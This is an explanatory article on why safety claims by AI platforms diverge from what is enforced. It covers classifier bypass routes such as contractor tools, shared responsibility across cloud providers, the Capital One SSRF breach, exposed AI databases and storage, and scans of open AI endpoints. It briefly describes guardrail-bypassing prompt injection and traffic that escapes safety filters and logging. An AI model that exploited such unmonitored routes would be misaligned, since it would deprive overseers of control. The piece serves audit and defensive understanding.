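# Gaps between claimed and actual safety guarantees on AI deployment platforms

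## What claimed, configured and enforced safety mean on an AI platform

An AI deployment platform is an online service through which people and companies send requests to an AI model that somebody else runs. The model's developer may sell this access directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon may sell it alongside the computers and storage it rents out. In either case, customers cannot inspect the underlying systems. The provider gives them safety claims, which are statements that a protection applies to a stated system, set of users or body of traffic. For instance, a provider might claim that it filters requests for help with weapons, or that no customer can reach another customer's data (called tenant isolation).

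A safety claim can be false without anybody having lied. For example, a filter can be off for months while the people responsible for it believe it is running. One reason is that many parties handle a request on its way to the model and back.

### The path of one request

A bank might run a customer-service chatbot on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and buy Claude through Foundry, the part of Microsoft's Azure cloud that sells access to AI models. Anthropic's set-up guide, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, gives enough detail to identify who operates nearly every step.

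1. A customer types a question. The bank's own application receives it, adds instructions and perhaps some account data, and sends it on. Any checking at this point is the bank's job.
2. The request arrives at an Azure address with a key or an identity token. Microsoft checks the credential, meters the usage and sends the bill.
3. The request goes to a service that Anthropic operates, either on Azure machines or on Anthropic's own infrastructure, depending on an option the bank picked at set-up. Anthropic's safety classifiers work here. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks dangerous ones.
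4. Claude writes an answer.
5. An output filter may read the answer before it goes back. This varies by model: in mid-2026 Microsoft listed additional classifiers on both input and output for Claude Fable 5, and for no other Claude model in its catalogue.
6. Azure's logging tools let the bank keep a record of requests and responses, and Anthropic advises it to keep at least 30 days' worth. Anthropic separately reviews the content that its safety systems flag, and stores the classifier scores on its own systems outside Azure.

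Three companies handle a single question about a mortgage. Microsoft bills the customer but runs neither the model nor its classifiers, and its terms class Claude as a non-Microsoft product.

The response an application receives when a request is blocked depends on whose filter blocked it. The application receives an error code when Microsoft's content filter blocks a request to a model it covers, but a success code, with the word "refusal" in one field of the response, when Fable 5's classifiers block one. A bank that counted errors to measure how often its safeguards block requests would therefore miss every block by Fable 5's classifiers.

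A traffic path is a route by which requests reach a model, such as the public interface, a cloud reseller, a contractor's tool or an internal test system. Popular models have several. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares three ways to reach Claude through AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic operates the whole stack for one. AWS operates the other two, which are both part of its Bedrock service but have different addresses. An auditor who hears only "we use Claude through AWS" therefore can't tell which company runs the model or which handles the data.

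### One policy, one switch and two routes

An invented company, Larkspur, publishes a policy that all traffic to its models passes through a safety classifier. The classifier is switched on in Larkspur's settings page and runs in the gateway that receives requests from the public. But Larkspur also pays contractors to rate the model's answers, and the engineers who wrote the contractors' tool connected it directly to the model because the gateway was slow.

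The claimed protection covers all traffic. The configured protection, meaning whatever should apply according to a settings page, policy file or written procedure, matches the claim. The enforced protection is what actually applied to a given request, user or machine at the time in question. In this case, the classifier read every public request but none of the contractors' requests. Checking that the classifier is switched on doesn't establish whether it read a particular request.

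Suppose Larkspur handles a million requests a day, and 20,000 of them come from contractors and bypass the gateway. The dashboard counts requests at the gateway, so it shows 980,000 of 980,000 requests filtered, or 100%, when the true figure is 98%. An employee who doubts the dashboard and types a forbidden question into the public website will get a refusal. The classifier doesn't check contractors' requests, so its log contains no flags against them, which can look like evidence that they behave well.

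In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call the employee's mistake an abstraction error, which occurs when an examiner tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. They add that AI systems change so often that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Larkspur could fix the contractor tool on Monday and break it again with a software update on Thursday.

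### Four ways the three come apart

The simplest cause of a gap is a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system less protected than its owner intends or believes. There are many ways to misconfigure a cloud service. With Microsoft's content filter, for example, a customer can write a strict custom filter, but it covers only the deployments (running copies of a model) that the customer has linked to it. If a colleague later creates another deployment and forgets to link it, the custom filter won't cover it.

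Monitoring also depends on configuration. In June 2026, customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to switch on a mode that, as AWS announced, let Bedrock share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, the model's developer. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Bedrock recorded this change under a different event source from its ordinary activity, so alarms set only on the usual source would have missed it. Three days after launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw the model, citing a US export-control directive, and InfoQ advised customers who had switched the mode on to restore the old default themselves. The article shows how a security team could have missed the change, but it names no customer that did.

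Sometimes a protection is missing even though every setting is as its owner intended, because the provider and the customer each think the other is responsible for it. Cloud companies try to prevent this by publishing a shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between the two. Under Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, the customer is always responsible for its data, devices, accounts and access decisions, while other duties pass to Microsoft as the customer rents more of the system. For AI services, Microsoft takes on platform-level safeguards and leaves prompt security to the customer.

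This is manageable with two parties, but the bank's chatbot has three, and many products have more. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a case in which an attacker types instructions that bypass a chatbot's guardrails and then extracts personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model developer accountable for the model's weakness to such instructions, the cloud provider for containing the damage, the application developer for input checks and data access controls, and the company that deployed the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach. CoSAI expects that, without an agreed split of responsibility, the model developer will blame the configuration, the cloud provider will blame the customer, and the application team will blame the model's limitations.

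CoSAI's remedy is to make exactly one party accountable for each component. This is a good rule but hard to follow. In its own lists of duties, CoSAI assigns input validation to both the application developer and whoever serves the model. Two firms reading those lists could both validate inputs, or each could leave it to the other. CoSAI gives no figures on how often neither firm does it.

A different sort of gap arises when a protection has an exception that outsiders cannot see. Somebody inside the company knows, or could easily find out, that the protection skips certain users or routes, but the customers, regulators and auditors who rely on the claim have no way to learn of it. For example, the engineers who built Larkspur's contractor tool knew that it bypassed the gateway. They may never have read the policy, and the people who wrote it may never have heard of the tool.

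Other claims are true as worded but cover less than readers suppose. Foundry offers some Claude models with the label "Hosted on Azure". The label is accurate, since the computation runs on Azure machines, but it doesn't cover where those machines are or who controls the data. Anthropic still processes the prompts and states openly in its guide that it operates the service. The only regional option keeps the computation in the United States. InfoQ (2026) reported that some European buyers had hoped Azure hosting would keep their data in Europe under Microsoft's control. One practitioner told other users that a big Dutch bank had barred Claude through Foundry because it does not.

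Safety claims also change over time. InfoQ reported in July 2026 that content flagged by Anthropic's safeguards could leave Azure for review. According to Anthropic's current guide, that content stays on Azure, and only data without prompts or answers is stored elsewhere. AWS made a similar change. In June it sent Fable 5 customers' data to Anthropic, but *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now commits AWS to storing and processing the data itself and sharing none of it with outside model developers. A customer relying on an old version of either company's terms would be mistaken about where its prompts go.

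One incident can involve several of these failures together. A wrong setting that nobody reports becomes an exception that outsiders cannot see.

### Layers, and the traffic that skips them

Providers usually use several safeguards in sequence, each meant to catch what the others miss. This is called layered protection, or defence in depth, and Microsoft describes its approach to AI safety in these terms. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* attributes refusals on Bedrock to the model's safety training, the model developer's acceptable-use policy and Amazon's own abuse detection. The acceptable-use policy is a document that blocks nothing until a person or a program applies it, so counting the layers in a provider's description can give too high a number. A single exception can also remove several layers at once, as when one internal flag switched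 off both the blocking and the logging for Anthropic's biological-weapons filters.

An exception is a user, route, system or period to which a protection does not apply. It is documented if somebody has recorded it where reviewers can see it, and undocumented otherwise. Many exceptions are legitimate. Researchers need to question a model without a filter to measure what it could do if misused, and a police analyst may have to give a model threatening messages that an ordinary filter would block. Anthropic states publicly that it gives some users access to models whose output its classifiers do not restrict. AWS keeps Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days to search for abuse. Until December 31, 2026, it exempts customers who qualify for a particular programme, and it publishes both the exemption and the end date.

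A company can also replace the protection it removes with something else. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of security practices. Such a commitment is weaker than a filter, but reviewers know it exists and can ask whether the testers kept it.

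The fault lies in leaving the exception out of a claim or a risk estimate. Larkspur's numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous on both routes, which makes 100 a day, and that the classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests it reads. If it read everything, about one a day would get through, and Larkspur would put that figure in its risk report. But two of the 100 arrive through the contractor tool, which bypasses the classifier. Those two get through, along with about one of the 98 that the classifier reads. An exception for 2% of the traffic therefore triples the risk, from about one dangerous request a day to about three, and the multiple would be larger with a better classifier. Assuming equal danger on both routes understates the risk, because anyone who means harm and learns of an unfiltered route will prefer it.

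Real risk estimates have contained this mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, did not consider the platforms on which contractors rated its models. The company corrected itself in August.

### Which gaps come to light

In each case in the following sections, a company, court, government body or outside researcher left a public record detailed enough to compare what people relied on with what actually ran. Several of those records are mainly the company's own account of itself. The cases are useful for learning how gaps arise and who finds them, but their reliance on public records makes them useless for estimating how often gaps occur.

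A gap enters the public record only if somebody looks for it, finds it and publishes it. Suppose a careful company has ten gaps, finds five and publishes all five, while a careless one has forty, finds two and publishes one. The careful company then appears in the record five times and the careless one once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, warns that the figures OpenAI and Anthropic release have this bias, because they vary with how much each company invests in detection.

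Collections of news reports have a similar problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cautions that the AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies on media coverage, reflects what people report more than what occurs. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) separate three quantities that a raw count combines: how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. They searched the same database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Of the twelve entries for 2025, six concerned individual people, three concerned safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A single company's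 decision to publish can outweigh everything else in such a series. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of a hundred, which is the right course for safety gaps on AI platforms at present.

Mandatory incident reporting does not yet ensure public disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to authorities but gives nobody a mandate to publish the reports. They also note that California's frontier AI law covers only a few developers and the most serious incidents, and does not provide for public disclosure either.

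One company's disclosure can prompt another to look for similar failures. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its model tests on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a failure, and found similar incidents going back to April. Anthropic has said that it publishes its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same ones. In August 2026, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which could mean that they had no such gaps or that they had not looked for them.

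## The Capital One breach and the division of responsibility in the cloud

In March 2019 an intruder copied the personal information of about 106 million people from storage that Capital One, a US bank and large credit card issuer, rented from AWS. The breach did not involve AI, but it is one of the most fully documented public cases of a failed cloud protection. It led to a criminal prosecution, a regulator's order and an academic case study. It also started an argument about who is at fault when a customer makes a mistake that the provider's design makes dangerous. That argument, like the shared responsibility model, now extends to companies that sell AI models through the cloud.

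### How the intruder reached the data

Capital One ran a web application firewall, a program that screens requests to a website, on a server it rented from AWS. Software on such a server often needs credentials to use other AWS services. The customer gives the server a role, a named set of permissions, and the software requests temporary credentials carrying those permissions from an internal AWS service called the metadata service. In 2019 the metadata service answered any simple request from the server itself.

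Outsiders could not contact the metadata service directly. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), citing a source with direct knowledge of the investigation, reports that a misconfiguration let the intruder make the bank's firewall relay requests to the service. The service returned the role's credentials because the request came from a server it was configured to accept. This technique is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

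Stolen credentials give an attacker only the permissions attached to them. The firewall's role could list the bank's storage folders and copy files out of them, though a firewall has little reason to read credit card applications. Krebs on Security reported that the role could read every file. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), which rests on an FBI agent's sworn statement, makes the narrower claim that the role could extract data from certain folders.

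According to the complaint, the first attempt was on March 12, 2019. On March 22 the intruder used the role to list the folders and copy files, including credit card applications. In *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, Neto, Madnick and colleagues put the volume at nearly 30 gigabytes. A file dated April 21 later turned up on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The file contained three commands and the names of more than 700 of the bank's folders.

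On July 17, a stranger e-mailed Capital One's address for reporting security problems to say that some of the bank's data appeared to be on GitHub. The bank tested the commands in the file, found that they worked, and confirmed the breach on July 19, 119 days after the data was copied on March 22. The file's web address included the full name of Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, and the FBI arrested her before the end of the month. She was later convicted. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* reports that, after an appeal, a judge again sentenced her to time served and five years of supervised release, and kept a restitution order of $40.7 million.

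About 100 million of the people affected lived in the United States, close to 40% of the adult population according to Seattle Met (2023). Lawyers on both sides of Thompson's trial had to acknowledge that their own data could be among the stolen records. For most people, the stolen data was limited to what they had written on a credit card application, such as a name, address, date of birth and income. According to the complaint, the files also held an estimated 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach* puts these figures at roughly 144,700 and 80,000, and adds about a million Canadian social insurance numbers.

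### The protections Capital One already had

Capital One had been expanding its use of the cloud since 2014, and Amazon presented it to other companies as a model customer. The bank had thought about security before the breach and had supported the development of tools for checking that cloud settings complied with policy.

The bank encrypted its data as standard. After the breach it said that the intruder's access had "also enabled the decrypting of data", but Neto and colleagues note that it never explained how. The most likely explanation is that the role had permission to decrypt the files as well as read them. The bank's own software could only use the data through a role with that permission. Encrypting stored files protects them if someone steals the disk, but not from someone using a role that can decrypt them. The bank had also replaced some of the more sensitive fields with stand-in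 values, a technique called tokenisation. This can protect data even from someone who can decrypt the file, provided the same role can't access the real values.

Logging also worked, in that it recorded the intrusion as it happened. Investigators could match the time of one command to the time on the GitHub file. The logs also contained warning signs. According to the bank, the firewall's role did not normally list storage folders. The role opened one of the stolen files only once between January 1 and July 20, on the day of the copying. Some of the connections came through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. An alert on any attempt by this role to list folders would have gone off on March 22. Neto and colleagues conclude that the bank had the evidence in its logs but neither blocked the access nor raised an alert afterwards.

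The Wall Street Journal reported that Capital One bought intrusion-detection software in late 2017 and had not finished installing it more than a year later. A list of the bank's security purchases would have included this software even though it was not fully in service.

The case study focuses on the bank's compliance programme. Neto and colleagues infer from banking guidance and the bank's job advertisements that Capital One followed the Cybersecurity Framework, a catalogue of recommended protections from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They matched each step of the intrusion with the recommendations that could have interrupted it and found 61 matches, with many recommendations appearing more than once. They judge that the bank managed credentials as the framework recommends but neglected the principle of least privilege, under which each role gets only the permissions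 it needs. Companies interpret the framework's recommendations themselves, so a control can satisfy a compliance review, or the kind of audit report that cloud providers give their customers, and still be too loose to stop an intruder. An intruder can also exploit a bad setting before compliance staff or auditors examine it.

The count of 61 is weak evidence of what the bank had neglected. The researchers worked from public documents and knew that the intrusion had succeeded, so they tended to class any protection that might have stopped it as having failed. Unlike a bank regulator, they could not establish what the bank's auditors had known.

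### What the regulator found

In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined Capital One $80 million. Its *Consent Order* (2020) traces the problems to about 2015, when the bank failed to establish effective risk assessment before moving its operations to the cloud. It also faults the bank's network security, its controls against data loss and its handling of alerts. Internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses and did not effectively tell the board's audit committee about the ones they found. The board failed to hold management accountable for some of the concerns the auditors did raise.

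A Capital One executive had given a more flattering account in material that AWS published in 2018, which Neto and colleagues quote. The executive said that the bank had built a risk framework for the cloud before it moved any work there, and that the framework met the same high bar as the one for its own data centres. That statement and the regulator's finding can both be strictly true, since the bank could have written a framework that did not work. Another company reading the AWS material while deciding whether to move to the cloud had no means of telling whether the framework worked.

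The order is less direct evidence about the breach than news reports suggested. Mondaq's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection with Bank Data Breach* points out that neither the order nor the press release explicitly mentions the breach, whereas Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) said the fine was for security practices that enabled the hack. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The size of the fine still shows how seriously the regulator took them, since the only earlier penalty under the same information security guidelines, in 2005, was $180,000. According to ORX News, the bank also had to submit plans to improve its cloud risk assessment, its testing of internal controls and its internal audit.

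### Amazon and the unsafe default

The order dealt only with the bank's conduct and did not settle whether Amazon shared the fault. Amazon maintained that its services had worked as designed. The company told Senator Ron Wyden in August 2019 that the causes were the bank's firewall and the broad permissions behind it, according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. Capital One attributed the problem to an error in its own infrastructure. American Banker's *Senators ask FTC to probe Amazon actions in Capital One breach* reports that Amazon also said it had given customers clear guidance on SSRF. At Thompson's trial, a senior AWS employee said security was about understanding and mitigating risk, "not about guarantying security".

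Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren rejected this in October 2019 and asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Amazon. In their letter, quoted in *Wyden and Warren to FTC* from Wyden's office, they called AWS's services "defective" and said Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft. Their complaint concerned a default, the setting that applies when a customer does nothing. Google had built mandatory protections against SSRF into its cloud in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, but AWS had not. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that the weakness was demonstrated in 2014 and that Amazon was warned about it in August 2018, seven months before the breach.

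In The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, an Amazon spokesperson responded that SSRF was one of many steps that followed the misconfiguration, and that the intruder could have used other methods given the access she already had. This is hard to assess without a map of the bank's network. According to the published account, though, the relayed request produced the credentials that opened the storage. Either company could therefore have prevented the theft without the other's help. Amazon could have made its metadata service refuse relayed requests, which would have stopped this intrusion before the intruder got the credentials. The bank could have narrowed the role's permissions so that the credentials gave access to nothing worth stealing.

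Wyden's stronger argument, made in his first letter to Amazon, was that when many customers make the same error, the underlying technology may be to blame, as Compliance Alliance reports. Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, replied that he knew of no other "noteworthy" compromises, though CIO Dive quotes him as allowing that AWS might not have heard about small ones. Later that month prosecutors accused Thompson of taking data from more than 30 other organisations, including a state agency and a public university. She had found her targets with a program that scanned AWS customers' servers for misconfigured firewalls. Schmidt said AWS would now scan for weak firewalls too and help customers fix them.

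In November 2019 AWS released a stricter version of the metadata service. Software must obtain a session token before it can request credentials, and a badly configured firewall usually won't relay the kind of request needed to get the token. AWS kept the old version running so that existing software would not break. Customers who wanted the protection had to switch the old version off themselves, so fixing an unsafe default became another of their responsibilities.

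Wyden has since made the same argument about Microsoft. His office's *Wyden Requests Federal Agencies Investigate Lax Cybersecurity Practices by Microsoft* accuses the company of blaming customers hit by an earlier hacking campaign for using default logging settings that Microsoft had chosen. A later letter from Wyden to the FTC concerns Kerberoasting, a technique that exploits an old encryption method in Microsoft's software. US agencies had been telling organisations to disable that method, a warning customers would not need if Microsoft had shipped the software with it off.

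### Are nearly all cloud failures the customer's fault?

Security companies often repeat that 99% of cloud security failures are the customer's fault. The figure began as a forecast by Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice to businesses. In a press release, Gartner (2015) predicted that "95 percent of cloud security failures will be the customer's fault" through 2020. The press release says that only a small percentage of incidents had been due to vulnerabilities on the provider's side, but it gives no number and cites no data.

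The forecast then changed, with no published measurement to explain why. Gartner (2018) extended it through 2022 and wrote "at least 95 percent". Panetta (2019), in the Gartner article *Is the Cloud Secure?*, gave 99% through 2025, under a heading with an instruction to act on predictions. Gartner's slide deck *You've Got Cloud Security All Wrong* (2020) gives more than 99% and leaves the year blank ("Through 20___").

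Other organisations have used the forecast as if it were a finding. IBM's *Cloud security evolution* uses it to support a passage on user error. The Center for Internet Security's *Cloud Security and the Shared Responsibility Model* (2020) opens with the 95% version, eight months after Gartner moved to 99%. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Security Posture Management Insight* quotes a 99% version on a page promoting software that checks customers' settings. Palo Alto Networks profits if readers believe the number, and so do cloud providers.

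The forecast may still be right. In *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (Security Boulevard, 2021), a former analyst wrote that 99% "feels right" and mostly matched his experience. But he took it as a sign that something needed to change, because cloud providers have more money, knowledge and staff for security than most of their customers.

The figure can also be high when the design is bad. Suppose that a provider has 10,000 customers, and that its default is safe only for those who configure a firewall correctly. One customer in a hundred gets it wrong, and intruders rob all 100 of them. Every failure is the customer's fault, so the statistic is 100%. A safer default would also have prevented every failure, but the statistic records only who made the last mistake, not who could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost.

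The forecast period ended in 2025, but breach records from 2025 and 2026 can't settle whether the forecast came true, because Gartner's published wording doesn't define a "failure" or explain how to determine fault. The Capital One breach would count as the customer's fault under Amazon's account and as a shared fault under the senators'. The espionage that prompted Wyden's complaint about Microsoft reached several US government agencies through one provider, so it is one failure if incidents are counted and many if victims are. When Microsoft's AI researchers exposed files on Microsoft's cloud, the customer and the provider were the same company, so fault can't be divided between them. Anyone who quotes a current percentage should explain how they handled these cases.

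These publications offer little evidence of how well customers understand their share of the duties. Microsoft introduced a paper on shared responsibility as an answer to something its customers often asked about, which suggests that the division was not obvious to them but does not show how many misunderstood it. Panetta wrote, also without figures, that many organisations had swung from overestimating cloud risks to underestimating them. Confusion about the division does not explain the Capital One breach. The bank accepted that the firewall was its own responsibility, and its engineers probably knew that the bank had to configure it.

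## Open databases and storage at AI services: Microsoft, DeepSeek and 302.ai

An outsider needed only a web address to reach data at Microsoft's research division, DeepSeek and 302.ai, whereas the Capital One intruder had to exploit a firewall to get credentials. Security researchers found the exposed data in all three cases, and each company closed off access after they reported it.

### Microsoft's download link

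In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published code for image recognition on GitHub, with a link to download the models from an Azure storage account. Wiz, the cloud security company that discovered the problem, reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the link gave access to the whole account, not just the models. It also gave full control, so a visitor could have deleted or overwritten files as well as read them.

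The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which grants access to anyone who has the link. The person creating the token chooses what it gives access to (one file, one container of files or the entire account), what visitors can do there, and when it expires. The creator's browser then fetches the account's secret key and uses it to sign these choices. Azure accepts any link with a valid signature and grants the access it specifies.

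The creator signs the link on their own computer, so Azure keeps no record of it and an administrator can't list the existing links. The storage account still looks private to anyone who inspects its settings. Logging can reveal only the links that people are using, and the owner has to turn it on for each account and pay extra. To cancel one link of this type, the owner must replace the key, which also breaks every other link signed with it.

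The first version of the link was due to expire on October 5, 2021, but on October 6 the expiry date was changed to October 6, 2051. Wiz reported the link on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later, nearly three years after it was first published. Wiz doesn't say when the private files were added, so they may have been exposed for less time.

Those files came to 38 terabytes and included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) said that the two employees had since left and that the account held no customer data.

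Microsoft regularly rescans its public repositories for exposed secrets. Its scanner flagged this link before Wiz found it, but Microsoft wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. Microsoft could have truthfully told a reviewer that it scanned its repositories while the link remained exposed.

The account's private status was the closest thing to a safety claim here, and it protected Microsoft's staff more than its customers. Microsoft maintained that Azure had no vulnerability and that users must handle such links carefully, ideally letting them last an hour or less. The researchers' link had 28 years left. Wiz put more of the blame on Azure for setting no upper limit on how long links last and keeping no list of them, much as the senators had blamed Amazon's default in the Capital One case. Azure already offered another type of link that lasts at most seven days. If the researchers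 had used it, their first link would have stopped working in July 2020.

### DeepSeek's log database

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a lower cost. Wiz checked which of the company's systems an outsider could reach. It found about 30 DeepSeek internet addresses, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot and a status page. It then looked beyond the two ports (numbered entry points on a server) that websites normally use. Within minutes of starting the search, it had found two others that led to a database that required no password.

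Anyone could open the database's query page in a browser and run commands. Wiz listed the tables and found one with more than a million log entries, which contained users' chats in plain text, details of internal systems, and API keys, which programs use as passwords. A visitor also had full control of the database and, depending on its configuration, might have been able to read other files on the server. Wiz did not try this, for ethical reasons.

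Nobody has published a start date for the exposure. The log entries went back to January 6. Going by the coverage in Fortune (2025), Wiz announced its discovery on January 29, after DeepSeek had closed the database, so the chats in that table can't have been open for more than about three weeks. The database could have been open for longer if DeepSeek had been deleting older entries. The number of people affected is also unknown, since a single message can produce many log entries.

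In its privacy policy at the time, DeepSeek told users that it kept their information on "secure servers" in China, but this was untrue of the chats in this database.

### 302.ai and the companies in the middle

302.ai gives its customers access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that anyone could open a storage area that 302.ai kept on Azure. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the storage area held 17.6 million files, totaling 22.72 terabytes. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not be certain, and the coverage does not give the date it began.

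Images, video and audio made up nearly all of the volume. More than 144,000 chat logs accounted for under 1% of the files but were probably the most sensitive part. Each recorded what the user typed, the model's answer, the time and the cost. Some included dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which users had probably typed themselves. At least 26,000 ZIP archives held further conversation data and attached files, so 144,000 is not a full count of the conversations.

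Several logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a well-known sex doll manufacturer. A shopper using that chatbot would have had little reason to know that 302.ai existed or to read its terms. Tech Times UK notes that users and businesses may have expected their documents to stay private, but that would have been their assumption, not a promise 302.ai made. A promise from the model's developer would not have protected the shopper either, because 302.ai's copy would have remained even if the developer had deleted every conversation immediately.

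Chat & Ask AI, an app that also passes users' questions to other companies' models, had a larger exposure. 404 Media reported that an independent researcher could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app stored them with Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. By default, Firebase made it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and the app let any authenticated user access the storage.

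### Exposure and theft

Data is exposed if an outsider could have read or copied it, even if nobody took it. The researchers got into all three systems, but neither they nor the companies have published evidence that a criminal did.

Cybernews found no sign of malicious access to 302.ai's files, but this is only mildly reassuring because an outside researcher usually can't see who accessed them earlier. The owner can check only if it kept access logs. Microsoft concluded that its exposure had put no customers at risk, but it did not say whether logging had been on for the account. DeepSeek's database was so easy to find that others running routine scans could well have found it.

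Rules that protect the data can also limit what researchers learn about an exposure. Trend Micro, a security company that studied other over-permissive SAS tokens at Microsoft, passed on Microsoft's instructions for future researchers. They may report a suspicious link, but using it to open somebody else's data breaks the rules of Microsoft's bounty programme, so a researcher who complies can't say what the link exposed.

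Proving that prompts were stolen usually requires a trap. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos planted unique web links and credentials in about two million prompts and sent them to AI services. Each link or credential could be read in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been inside the systems of three companies that run AI models for others, in one case since mid-July, and that none of the three knew.

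The largest of these breaches exposed a couple of hundred planted AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in a single request, during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker stole every request sent in those periods. The attacker tried some of the keys within hours. Some keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before a model ran, which suggests that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. Dragos inferred that the attacker had almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because they passed through the same systems.

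Some of the stolen prompts carried a setting called Zero Data Retention, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing them. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, dropped three providers and withdrew the setting from 125 endpoints, the addresses where programs accept requests. An intruder who copies requests as they arrive can defeat the setting even if the provider honours it. But Dragos found an unnamed Chinese AI lab fetching the secret links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. In that case, the company receiving the prompts was itself using data that customers had asked it not to keep or collect.

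The method detects thieves only if they try a key or open a link, so Dragos would not have detected someone who only copied the prompts.

### Why tests of the model miss an open database

Safety testers send prompts to a model and grade its answers. The software around the model produces the logs, and putting a password on them doesn't affect the answers. If a tester had sent DeepSeek's chatbot 10,000 dangerous requests in January 2025 and it had refused them all, its score would have been perfect whether the database was open or closed. If the tester had used the public service, the test prompts might even have ended up in the open logs.

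A person could read the database without sending the model a request, so better refusals or a safety classifier would not have helped.

Microsoft's link also allowed visitors to change the models. Wiz points out that the files used a format that can run hidden code when a program loads them. An attacker could have replaced a tested model with an infected copy, and the code would have run before the model processed any images. Wiz did not report that anyone had done this. Tests of the original file would not have detected the replacement, but comparing the two files would have shown that they differed.

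The checks that find these openings are ordinary security work, such as looking for unexpected open ports, trying to open storage addresses without a password, and searching public code for links that grant too much access.

### What scans for exposed AI endpoints count

Researchers can run some of these checks across the whole internet. In September 2026, Paganini reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN had counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before the server answers a web request.

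A scan of this kind identifies AI software by how machines respond on the public internet, then checks whether the response includes a request for credentials. A positive result shows that a stranger can reach the software, but not that the machine holds private data or even that the stranger can use a model on it. Some programs answer the first request without a key but require one for further actions.

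In another scan, Wiz tested LiteLLM, a program that companies use to route requests to several AI providers. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that Wiz could reach 3,074 of these systems, and that 294 were definitely open because they accepted a well-known example password for the administrator. The other 2,780 rejected it but may have had other weaknesses.

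Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025) describes a search by Cisco's Talos team for Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machine. Using a search tool for internet-connected machines, the team found just over 1,100 exposed endpoints, most of them within ten minutes. Only about 20% offered models that a stranger could use. If the same share applied to Mysterium's count, about 7,000 of the endpoints Mysterium found would have usable models, but the two scans may have covered very different software.

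The length of a scan also affects the total. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a study of Ollama machines over time, found that 36% appeared only once. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. A long study that counts every machine it sees will therefore report a much larger number than a single-day scan, even if the number online at any moment stays the same.

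Mysterium sells a virtual private network, which people buy to protect their privacy online, so alarming numbers are good for its business. *What's Inside the World's Open Buckets* (Zukas, 2026), a similar study it had published in May, warned that a growing share of the data people hand to companies sits in open cloud storage. Wiz and Tailscale also sell products that address the problems they publicise. This gives each company a reason to prefer the broadest definition of "exposed", though it is no reason to think that the counts are wrong.

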